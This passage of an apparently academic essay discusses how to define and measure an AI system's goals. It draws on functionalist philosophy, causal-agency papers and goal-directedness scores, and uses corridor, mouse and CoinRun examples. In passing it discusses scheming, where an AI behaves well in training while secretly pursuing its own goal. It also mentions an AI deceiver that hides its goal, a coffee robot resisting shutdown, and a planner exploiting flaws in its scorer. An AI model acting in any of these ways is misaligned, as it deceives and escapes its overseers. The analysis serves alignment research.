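June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI attempts to write such a definition in full, as computer code. She wanted to give a future AI an ethical goal calculated from people's values, so she defines the goals of human brains. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she assumes unlimited computing power and a causal model of the whole world, including every adult's brain, in full physical detail. The task is then to work out from this model what each brain believes and values.

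Her answer is to look for the *decision algorithm* that the brain runs, a description in terms of degrees of belief and preferences. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a function must translate brain states into states of the algorithm. Roughly, letting the brain run and translating the result must always give the same decision as translating the brain's state first and letting the algorithm decide. For the coin planner, the function would translate the contents of its memory into a pair such as ("coin on the left", "coin"). The algorithm's decision, "go left", would have to match what the circuits then do.

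More than one algorithm may pass, so Ku ranks them. A good one compresses the brain's causal behaviour into a short description, has coherent probabilities, chooses suitable means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. Ku, who calls herself a functionalist, says that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role. To specify that role, she draws on Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation and on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Her ranking also provides a way to choose among near-realizations, for which Lewis had no measure. It still requires a judgement about how much irrationality to attribute to a brain for the sake of a shorter description.

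Ku ultimately wants to find a brain's *rational utility function*, the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions, by its own standards, about what to value. To find it, the AI simulates possible continuations of the person and gives more weight to those that meet the person's standards while remaining the same person. The resulting values are not the ones that drive the brain at present. That may suit an account of ethics, but a safety researcher who asks what goal a trained network has usually wants to know what is driving it now.

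Nobody could run the full calculation. Ku says its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential", and that it uses the length of the shortest possible description, which is uncomputable and would need an approximation. Her proposal is best read as a definition, without a method for checking whether a real brain meets it.

One reader objected that the inside of a brain does not determine what it values, just as the inside of a thermostat does not determine whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner. Someone who met a human with electrodes stimulating the pleasure centres might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. Someone who met humans in their ancestral environment might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy children, even though the brains are much the same. The reader concluded that the role of a desire extends into the environment.

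Under the corridor theory, a system's goal can change even if its circuits don't. If a mirror in front of the coin planner's camera swaps left and right, the planner walks away from the coin every time. The state that a coin on the left produces now makes it go right, so clause 3 fails and the coin is no longer its goal. Ku disagrees. She thinks the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, so the planner's target is something like a certain camera image, with or without the mirror. On her view, more sophisticated systems refer to outside things as "the cause of this and that sensory state". Which things those are depends on the world, but the rule for picking them out does not. Both positions are coherent, but on either one, predicting where the planner will go requires knowing about the mirror.

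### Adapting to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This distinguishes agents from things that merely have useful effects, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

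Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,$$

against 0.3 if it heads left. Now change *q* to 0.1 and let the mouse find out, for instance over many trials. Heading left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that is after the cheese switches. It also switches if *p* drops to 0.25, because the ice then usually carries it the wrong way.

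Kenton and colleagues cut variables off from their effects to find out which outcomes a system pursues for their own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse still adapts to changes in where the cheese is, so getting the cheese counts as its goal. A second check cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects. If the mouse still adapted, it would not be doing so for the sake of the outcome.

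None of the three corridor machines is an agent by this definition. The coin planner's move changes with the layout, but its rule for choosing moves stays the same. If someone swaps its controls, so that the command "left" takes it right, it will go to the wrong end every time. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies produced by reinforcement learning aren't agents either, because they are frozen after training. They count the training process as an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different world, and they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But the training process would adapt in this way whether it had produced a coin planner, an end planner or a reflex, so we can't tell from this adaptation which goal the finished network has.

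The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, position becomes the mouse's goal. Similarly, someone who modelled the CoinRun agent without a variable for the coin could conclude that a coin-seeking agent's goal was to reach the right-hand end. The number of agents may change too. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions using estimates from a *critic* of the reward each action will bring. A detailed model treats these as two agents. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, the critic's goal is an accurate estimate, and neither has the reward itself as its goal. A coarser model has one agent, with an incentive to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

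"Discovering Agents" proves that its procedure finds the correct diagram of agents and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change. Experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they choose, and the agents must be able to take this into account. The proof also makes an assumption about how decisions and goals connect, which fails in some ordinary cases. For example, when a human and a robot share one goal, the procedure merges them into one agent.

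In the comments on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's post announcing the paper, Ryan Carey asked how to apply the definition to a physical system, where nobody has marked which parts are the policy. He wondered whether a spinal reflex would count, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that evolution would have given humans a different reflex in a different kind of world. He therefore traced the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat inherits agency from its designers. He hoped for a later account of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. The corridor case requires such an account, because the end planner and the reflex could have had exactly the same training.

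### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another way to find out why an agent acts is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent still has a reason to act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it is an unintended side effect.

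In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π and could have followed another, π̂. It intends a set of outcomes *Y* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\!\left[U_{Y_\pi}\right].$$

The left side is the utility *U* that the agent expects from π. The right side is the utility it would expect from π̂ if the outcomes in *Y* were fixed at the values π would have given them. No smaller set may satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects. The full definition also allows the outcomes to be fixed only under certain chance conditions. For the coin planner with the coin on the right, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. With the coin guaranteed, going left is also worth 1, so the planner intends to get the coin. The end planner does not intend this, because going left is worth nothing to it even with the coin guaranteed.

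This definition covers means as well as ends. Under it, a robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine, and resist being switched off on the way. That is useful for safety, though it makes "intended outcome" broader than "goal". The definition is also *subjective*, since it uses the agent's own utilities and causal model. To apply it, one must already know what the agent believes and wants, so it cannot replace a definition of those states.

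Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, under which a system intends an outcome if fixing that outcome changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention, provided that it departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain. Without robust optimality, the definitions can disagree, as the corridor example shows. If someone rebuilt the corridor so that both directions led to the right end, a robustly optimal end planner would notice and no longer prefer going right. But the earlier end planner has a map that records only the coin's side, so it keeps going right, as the reflex does. It therefore intended to reach the end under the subjective definition but not under the behavioural one.

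Ward and colleagues also apply the behavioural definition to CoinRun. The original agent ignored even a coin placed directly in front of it, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin. They concede that a complete check would have to cover every minimal set of outcomes, which is infeasible. They also use "policy" more loosely than Kenton and colleagues, since the second agent responded to the new level without any change to its weights.

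Their other tests used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When told to make the user say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said "banana" but continued if the user said "apple", as one would expect if "banana" was the intended outcome. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English but, oddly, refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Fixing the outcome "the user knows how to make C-4" changed the model's behavior, so the definition, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

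Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the mention of C-4 made being harmless outweigh being helpful. In terms of the corridor example, the added sentence may have changed either the map state or the target state, and the experiment can't show which. The clauses of a causal role require changing one state while the other stays fixed, and editing a prompt doesn't guarantee that.

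### Recovering the agent's model of the world

Later work in this line has concentrated on the belief half of the definition. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, shows how to work out an agent's causal model from its choices when its utility function is known. The experimenter mixes two interventions in many random proportions and counts how often the agent makes each choice, to estimate the proportion at which it switches from one decision to another. Suppose we know that the agent in the corridor cares only about the coin, and it goes left only when we put the coin there in over 80% of trials. It must then be treating our 80% as an even chance.

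Repeating this for many pairs of interventions recovers the whole model. According to Levine, the theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the decision doesn't alter the facts that determine its value. If the agent chooses perfectly under every intervention, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility, and if it falls slightly short, they determine the model approximately. A follow-up by Richens, Everitt and David Abel concerns agents that can pursue many different multi-step goals on request. The policy of such an agent can be used to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each new state of its environment, and the estimates get more accurate as the goals get longer.

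In both results, the experimenter supplies the goal and recovers the beliefs. Levine also points out that the model recovered in the 2024 theorem is implied by the agent's competent choices, which does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents it. An agent could pass these tests without anyone finding the state that plays the role of B, and the tests are not designed to look for G.

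## Comparison with functionalism about beliefs and desires

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, not their material. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1960s, nearly always in relation to human beliefs, desires and pains. Defining an AI system's goals by their causal role applies the same idea to a new case and raises most of the same disputes, including where the description of the role should come from.

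### Four sources for the role

One source of causal-role definitions is common sense, which Lewis used for human minds. *Reduction of Mind* (Lewis, 1994) describes everyday psychology as a shared understanding of how people work mentally, built up over thousands of years of watching one another. The roles are defined without reference to nerve cells, so Lewis allows that currents on a silicon chip, or even an enormous assemblage of beer cans, might have filled them. A network's material therefore doesn't disqualify it from having goals.

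*Psychofunctionalists* use scientific psychology to identify the causal roles that define beliefs and desires. Suppose the best theory of human desire required that each success strengthen the desire through a reward signal in the brain. A network whose weights stay fixed after training would then have no desires, however reliably it reached its targets.

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam identified mental states with the states in a *machine table*. For every state a machine can be in and every input, the table lists the output and the next state. Each of these states is a state of the whole machine. If an agent can have any of 10 targets and any of 1,000 maps, its table needs 10,000 states, and a particular target is just something that 1,000 of them have in common. The table is therefore a clumsy way to define one goal, because the goal doesn't appear in it as a separate state with its own causes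 and effects. Lewis's method avoids this by describing several states at once. (Putnam himself later argued that practically any physical object realizes such a table.)

*Teleofunctionalists* define a state by what it is for, which usually depends on its history. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that philosophers of biology often say a heart's goal is to beat because hearts survived and spread by beating. For a machine, the relevant history might be its designers' intentions. A teleofunctionalist could say that the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin, as its trainers intended, and that it malfunctions whenever it runs past one. But one could equally say that training selected the agent for running right, since that also earned the reward.

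Tugby contrasts this with theories on which goal-directedness depends on how a system currently works. On these theories, an outcome is a system's goal if the system reaches it from different starting points or by different routes, and compensates for disturbances on the way. He cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that kills innocent people, which its designer did not intend. People near the weapon need to know how it works, whatever its designer intended.

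History may be more useful for explaining what a system's outputs mean. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, propose a teleofunctionalist account of how an AI system's output can describe a person. In their main example, a network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. With other training data, the same initial program could have ended up predicting people's favourite films, so it is hard to explain why "550" is a credit score without mentioning the training. But a safety researcher who asks about a system's goal usually wants to know what the system will do, and its present organisation matters more for that than its history.

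### Whether "goal" names the role or its occupant

A functionalist also has to decide whether a word like "pain" or "goal" names the role or the state that occupies it. Lewis chose the occupant. Just as X in the detective's story turns out to be Plum, a mental state is whatever physical state plays its role. On this view, if the target state of one coin planner is the number in a certain memory cell, that number is its goal, while another coin planner's goal might be a pattern across 300 activations.

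*The Theory-Theory*, a chapter by the philosopher Stephen Stich, explains why many functionalists choose the role. Quite different physical states would probably play the role in humans, sharks and Martians with toothache, so there may be no physical state that all three share. Most functionalists conclude that to have a toothache is to be in some state or other that plays the role. On this view, the two coin planners have exactly the same goal.

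Whether "goal" refers to the causal role or to its occupant makes no difference to any prediction about the planners, but it affects how researchers should report their results. Researchers who say they have found, copied or erased a goal must mean an occupant, since only an occupant has a location in the network, but if they say that two models of different design share a goal, they must mean the role. Lewis says he doesn't know whether he is a "functionalist", because people dispute the meaning of the term.

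Lewis's version allows a state to count as a belief or desire even if it only nearly fits the role that everyday psychology gives it. He therefore accepts that there could be a resolute deceiver who always acts as if his mental states were different, and a totally paralysed person with a rich mental life. States that depart too far from everyday psychology don't count, though the limit is vague. An AI system that had one goal and consistently acted as if it had another would be such a deceiver. But this tolerance makes a claim about the system's goal harder to refute, because anyone who fails to find the expected effects can say that the system is hiding them. A testable definition therefore has to specify which interventions would reveal the goal.

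Lewis also softened his rule about ties. By 1994, he thought it might be better, sometimes or always, to treat a name with two equally good occupants as ambiguous between them than as referring to nothing. In the thermostat with the copied number, "set point" would then be ambiguous between the number and its copy, which is a more sensible result.

### Dispositions, stances and representations

*Dispositionalists* say that to want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a version by Robert Stalnaker, in which someone desires an outcome if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true. He defines belief similarly, by reference to desires, so the two definitions depend on each other, as in the corridor theory. But he defines desire without mentioning any internal mechanism. The end planner and the reflex both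 go right in either layout, so if only their moves count, they want the same thing.

Many dispositionalists also count dispositions to change from one inner state to another, which makes their view a kind of functionalism. They could tell the two machines apart, because only the end planner has a target state to switch.

We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and will choose good moves. Daniel Dennett calls the third method the *intentional stance*, and he holds that any system whose behaviour it predicts well really does have beliefs and desires. To exclude thermometers, he adds that the intentional stance must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. In the corridor, we can predict everything the reflex does from "the motor turns it right", so there is no reason to attribute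 a goal to it.

The meaning of "better" is less clear for a large network. With enough computing power, someone could predict its outputs exactly from its weights. The intentional stance is better only because it takes much less computation, and how much less depends on the resources of the person making the prediction. On Lewis's view, whether a state occupies the role doesn't depend on anyone's resources. Dennett's test also treats two systems alike if they would behave alike in every situation, whereas Lewis's allows that only one of them has the goal if they work differently inside.

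*Representationalists* require an inner state that stands for something. Jerry Fodor's version, which *AI Wellbeing* also discusses, has three conditions. First, the states must have contents that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. Second, they must have causal powers. Third, what everyday psychology says about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. A functionalist can readily accept the last two. The first is harder to test, because it requires an account of what makes a state in a network stand for the coin. According to the corridor theory, the value "coin" is about the coin because it sends the agent wherever the map shows the coin. Fodor would probably want more than this causal link.

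### Language agents as a test case

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply these views to *language agents*, programs that give a language model a memory and a way to make plans. Their main examples are agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a text describing its occupation, relationships and goals. It records its observations as English sentences in a "memory stream" and uses the language model to rate their importance, draw general conclusions and write a plan for the day. One agent, whose text gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

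Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the sentence describing the agent's goal is its desire. Nearly every view of desire supports them, and only psychofunctionalists have an obvious reason to object. The agent is disposed to act in ways that tend to produce a successful party, and an observer would struggle to explain its conversations without mentioning the party. The sentence has a meaning and directly affects behaviour, as Fodor requires, so the agent's language of thought is English. And because the designers made the agent's sentences work as everyday psychology says beliefs and desires do, Lewis's Ramsey sentence seems to be true of the agent almost automatically.

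The design doesn't quite show that the sentence plays this role, though. Someone would have to test that, for instance by deleting the sentence halfway through the week. The agent also stores its plans and conclusions in the memory stream, so it might carry on organising the party because of those, in which case several sentences would share the role. If it carried on after someone had deleted every mention of the party, the cause would have to be in the language model or in the other residents' responses.

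The goal may also not be in the file at all. A person's to-do list affects what they do only because they want to do what is on it. Similarly, the sentence about the party has an effect because the language model has learned to act on such sentences. Changing either the sentence or the model would change what the agent pursues. A definition could treat the sentence as the occupant and the model as background machinery, or treat both together as the occupant. Someone who only wants to redirect the agent would edit the sentence, but the model matters more to someone worried that it will ignore its instructions.

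In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) applies Lewis's view to language models. She argues that critics who say a text predictor cannot think confuse the training objective with the mechanism a network develops to meet it. If the most efficient way to predict text involves an internal model of the world, that model could play the role of beliefs. She considers aims and desires more complex, and thinks the goals humans pursue probably depend on human neurophysiology. She also cites surveys in which most people attributed knowledge and planning to language models. The surveys show how easily people apply everyday psychology to these systems, but people would probably give the same answers in response to fluent text whether or not anything inside the systems played the roles of beliefs and desires.

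### Too liberal, too narrow, or just a table

Ned Block argued that functionalist theories tend to attribute minds to too many things or too few. If the roles that define mental states are abstract, a whole nation could count as having a mind. Each citizen would carry out one small part of the machine table, communicating with the others by radio, and together they would control an artificial body. If the roles are specific enough to exclude the nation, they may also exclude intelligent creatures unlike us. Block called such theories chauvinistic.

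The first half of this objection is weaker for goals than for pain. It is hard to believe that the nation feels a toothache. But if the citizens' messages steered the body around every obstacle to a coin, it wouldn't be strange to say the system had the goal of reaching the coin. A definition of "goal" that includes many simple things may still be useless, as it would be if it included every falling stone, but that is a practical fault.

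The charge of chauvinism is more serious, because it can apply to the way a theory describes behaviour. Lewis noticed that a theory about moving arms and legs wouldn't fit aliens of another shape. He suggested describing a movement by what it would achieve in suitable circumstances. For example, a kick is a movement that would have sent a ball to a teammate if a ball had been in front of the foot. This description assumes nothing about the kicker's mind, so it could be true of a mindless machine. Researchers can describe a language agent's outputs in the same way, for example as text that would have invited a neighbour to a party if the neighbour had received it.

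Block also imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length. It converses like an intelligent person, but it only looks up entries that its programmers wrote in advance. Block used this example to argue against behavioural definitions of intelligence. A functionalist can agree with him, because the machine lacks the inner causes that the causal roles require.

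A small table is harder to exclude. Suppose a machine in the corridor has two lines in its memory, "if the coin is on the left, go left" and "if the coin is on the right, go right". It behaves just like the coin planner. It also satisfies the corridor theory if its camera reading counts as the map state and its first line as the target state. With the first line unchanged, the machine goes to the coin on either side. If someone changes "go left" in that line to "go right", the machine always goes right. With only two layouts, the theory can't distinguish a target from an entry in a table.

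In a lookup table covering 1,000 coin positions, each line would affect only one position, so no single line would play the required causal role. The definition needs a further clause to rule out counting the whole table as one state. It could require, for example, that one change to the target state also redirect the agent on maps it has never encountered. A complete table soon becomes impossible because it needs an entry for every possible case. If an agent can receive any of 10 observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. Real networks are more likely to combine memorised responses to some situations with computed responses to others.

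### Typical causes and goals that no system has had

*The Theory-Theory* raises a less famous problem. Common sense can define a pricking pain by its typical causes and effects, such as a pin and a wince, but most beliefs have no typical stimulus or behaviour. Stich's example is his belief that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta, as Burkina Faso was called until 1984. This belief would hardly ever show in his behaviour unless somebody offered him fifty dollars to name an African capital. Nobody has ever believed that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, so that belief has never had any causes or effects.

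Goals have the same problem, because getting the coin involves no characteristic movement. The agent may have to go left, go right or jump. The corridor theory deals with this by describing what the agent would do if someone set its states to certain values, so it applies even to targets the agent has never had.

A second difficulty is that a belief has infinitely many links to other beliefs, so a definition could never list them all. The same problem arises for systems that take instructions in ordinary language, because a user can always type a new goal, and no list of goals and effects could cover every one. A definition of such a system's goals needs a general rule connecting what a target state represents with what the system does, so it depends on an account of representation after all.

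### Do goals require experience?

Some objections to functionalism are about conscious experience. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, Mary learns all the physics of colour in a black-and-white room. When she then sees colour for the first time, she seems to learn what seeing it is like. Lewis denied that this refutes materialism, but many philosophers think such cases show that an account of causes and effects leaves experience out. This would be a serious fault in a definition of pain, but it is a fault in a definition of goals only if having a goal requires experience.

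*AI Wellbeing* discusses two views on which having beliefs or desires might depend on having experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief involves dispositions to have certain experiences as well as to act and think in certain ways. A system with only the dispositions to act and think would be a borderline believer. On the *hedonic theory*, to desire that something be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so if networks feel nothing, they have no desires.

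Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from a sense of duty without taking any pleasure in it. They add that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires without being sure they were conscious. Neither example will convince a committed opponent, who can say that the dutiful person has no desire and that we would only be guessing that the aliens had beliefs and desires.

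We don't need to settle the dispute to define goals. Chris Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting something: being disposed to try to get it, and being genuinely attracted to it. He thinks only attraction matters to how well someone's life goes. Predicting where an agent will go requires only the first sense. We can predict that the coin planner will go left even if nothing attracts it.

### Can a distributed network have a separable goal?

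In 1990, William Ramsey (not the Ramsey of the Ramsey sentence), Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that certain neural networks, if they were good models of human memory, would show that there are no beliefs. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Everyday psychology defines "belief", so beliefs exist only if something plays the role it describes.
2. According to everyday psychology, beliefs are separable, so one can cause an action while another does nothing. A woman who believes that it will rain and that a friend wants an umbrella back may take the umbrella for just one of these reasons.
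3. A distributed network stores many pieces of information in the same weights, so it has no separate state for each of them.
4. Human memory is a network of this kind.

It follows that nothing in us plays the role, so there are no beliefs. This argument is a form of *eliminativism*, the view that the states of everyday psychology do not exist.

A similar argument about goals requires the target state to be separable from the map state. It doesn't need an equivalent of the fourth premise, which was a conjecture about the brain, because the AI systems in question are networks. In this respect, it is stronger than the argument about beliefs.

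But the third premise doesn't follow from the way such networks store information. Suppose a network represents its map by a number *b* and its target by a number *g*, but has only two units, with activations

$$u = b + g, \qquad v = b - g.$$

The target is spread over both units, so both change when it changes. It can still be changed separately, because adding 1 to *u* and subtracting 1 from *v* raises *g* by 1 and leaves *b* unchanged. Another network might contain only a collection of habits, each triggered by some part of the scene, and then no edit would change the target alone. Researchers have to examine a network to find out which of these it is like.

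Suppose they find that the target isn't separable. Papineau would then question the second premise. He divides the assumptions about a term into those that definitely belong to its definition, those that perhaps do, and those that definitely don't. This vagueness is harmless as long as the first group picks out exactly one thing and that thing satisfies the second group too. It causes trouble when the thing fails something in the second group. Papineau suggests that the separability of beliefs may be an assumption of this kind. If states in the brain did everything else that beliefs do but weren't separable, nothing would determine whether they were beliefs. Stich himself had come to a similar conclusion by 1991. (Papineau doesn't think that the networks are right about the mind, and assumes it only for the sake of argument.)

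Scientists have resolved such cases both ways. They once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric and that electricity was a fluid too. When both ideas proved wrong, they concluded that caloric doesn't exist but kept the word "electricity". Papineau sees no principle behind the difference. He suspects that scientists who want to continue a tradition keep its words, while those who want to break with it say that the old thing never existed.

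A laboratory could face the same choice. Suppose it finds a pattern that, together with what the network registers, determines where the agent goes in every maze, but nobody can alter this pattern without distorting the map. Researchers could describe this finding by saying either that the agent has an inseparable goal or that it has no goal. Papineau recommends making the definition more precise, but doubts that there is usually an objective reason to do so one way rather than another. In AI safety there is a practical reason, because anyone who wants to edit a goal, or predict what an agent would do with a different one, needs the goal to be separable. It therefore seems best to make separability part of the definition and to use another name for patterns that meet only the other conditions.

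### The dispute over goal realism

A related debate among AI safety researchers began with *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well in training while secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Joe Carlsmith had set out a *counting argument* that training should be more likely to produce a schemer than a non-schemer, other things being equal, because schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals, while non-schemers need fairly specific ones.

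Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers on other problems, yet such networks do generalise. They then consider whether counting might still be legitimate for goals because goals are more basic than behaviour, a view they call *goal realism* and reject. Belrose later explained that the argument against goal realism was only a fallback for readers who still trusted the counting, but it is the part that matters for defining "goal".

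Belrose and Pope defend *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is just a way of classifying behaviour. They think a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people may then describe the result as pursuing a goal. They mainly argue against the idea that a system has a "goal slot" whose contents someone could replace, after which the rest of the system would smoothly pursue the new goal. The corridor theory's target state is such a slot.

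Their first argument, which quotes Beren Millidge, is that slots are inefficient because an agent able to switch to any goal has to retain information that is useless for its current one. This is plausible for a network with a single task, like the end planner, which has no use for its record of the coin's position. It is less convincing for a system trained to follow thousands of different instructions. A network trained as a whole may also still develop separate parts, just as animals evolved organs without being assembled from them.

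Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective may reveal little about a system's behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate *N* plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that when *N* is very large, the system will choose plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They conclude that "avoid lawsuits" is a poor description of what the system pursues.

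This conclusion is right, but a causal-role definition supports it. The score makes the system choose low-scoring plans, so under that definition the system's goal is a low score among the plans on offer. Whether those plans prevent lawsuits depends on the classifier. If *N* is 1, the score doesn't affect the choice, so under the same definition nothing plays the role of a goal. The example shows that calling something an "objective" doesn't determine what it does, which is the reason for defining goals by their roles.

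Another argument comes from Fodor, who observed that when nearly every small black dot in the air is a fly, a frog that aims at dots eats as well as one that aims at flies. He concluded that natural selection couldn't explain which one the frog aims at. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that the frog has no perfectly exact goal to explain, because representations are always fuzzy. As with the mouse and its cheese, an experimenter could still rule out some candidate goals, in this case by throwing the frog a black pellet. Differences between the remaining goals would matter only if they led to different behaviour in the cases people care about.

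Their most general argument, given in a footnote, is that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. But the same is true of a thermostat. If its set point changes from 18 to 21 degrees, the heater will behave differently at 19, and nobody concludes that the heater's behaviour is more basic than the set point that controls it. They also say that a change of goal with no effect on behaviour in any situation would have no practical consequences. But the end planner and the reflex behave alike in every layout of the corridor, and further training could still affect them differently. It might turn the planner into a coin-seeker by changing one state, while the reflex would have to develop a map and connect it to its motor. The two machines' responses to retraining could be counted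 as behaviour too, but then explaining a difference in behaviour requires a difference inside the machines.

Other replies concerned the counting argument. One commenter defended Belrose and Pope, pointing out that a few randomly placed coins were enough to improve the CoinRun agent, even though countless strange goals would have fitted the same training. Another answered that a scheming system could earn high reward with any goal, and that the CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme. The dispute was still going on two years later, in the May 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*.

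A functionalist can disagree with both sides by holding that goals can be physical states that we identify by what they do. On this view, goals don't have to be more basic than the mechanisms that realize them, or mere summaries of behaviour. If Belrose and Pope are right that a particular network contains only habits, then no state in that network plays the causal role of a goal, but a state in another network still may.

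### Better access, but no everyday theory

Researchers with access to a network can record every activation, run it again from exactly the same state, copy it, and change one value to see what follows, none of which they can do with a human brain. When Lewis wrote that science would find the occupants of human mental roles, he was mostly predicting future research, but someone studying a network can start looking for the occupants of similar roles now.

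It is hard to know what to search for. Lewis thinks everyday psychology is largely right, and in far better condition than phlogiston theory was, because people have relied on it for so long. We have no similar body of shared knowledge about trained networks, because we have observed them for only a few years and their designs keep changing.

The functionalist theory of human beliefs and desires doesn't carry over easily to language models, even though they talk about wants and plans as people do. We trust one another's reports partly because we have similar brains and a common evolutionary history, which a language model doesn't share. It is also unclear which comparison group should determine what is typical. For a person the group is other people, but for a network it might be its copies, its earlier versions, or networks that differ from it only in their random starting weights.

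This makes a failed search hard to interpret. If researchers search a whole network and find nothing that plays the role they defined, the network may have no goals, or the researchers may have described a role that fits people but not networks.

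## What behaviour alone can show about a goal

Most attempts to measure goals have started from behaviour, because recording what a network does requires no theory of its internals. Several different goals can usually explain the same behaviour. Some differences between these goals never matter, some can be resolved with more observation, and a few would remain unresolved even if we knew what the system would do in every situation.

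### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a behavioural definition of a goal, similar to the intentional stance, and turns it into a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese appear on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes to one side. The utility function *U* is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

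A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because the mouse could be good or bad at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility the mouse could achieve, and for each one they take the most random policy that achieves it. They measure randomness by *entropy*, which for a choice with probabilities *pᵢ* is −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*. It is 0 when one option is certain and ln 2, or about 0.693, for a fair coin toss. Taking the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it gets cheese. For a single choice, these policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more reliably.

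If Π*_U* is the set of these policies, the score of the mouse's actual policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D\mid \text{inputs to } D)-\ln\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

where *D* runs over the system's decisions and |*D*| is the number of options in each. This is how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse than random guessing does.

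Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, whichever side it is on. The best predictor also assigns that choice a probability of 90%, which requires β = ln 3. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, against −0.693 for random guessing, so the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. In this case the score equals ln 2 minus the entropy of the choice. For a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193, and MacDermott and colleagues report 0.19. A mouse that never misses scores 0.693. A mouse that always goes to the right is just as predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time. The mouse scores 0 because the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin toss.

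A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.368, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental. They mention the option of multiplying the score by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance, which would give this mouse −0.368. The signed version seems better for safety work, where it matters whether a system is causing an outcome or preventing it.

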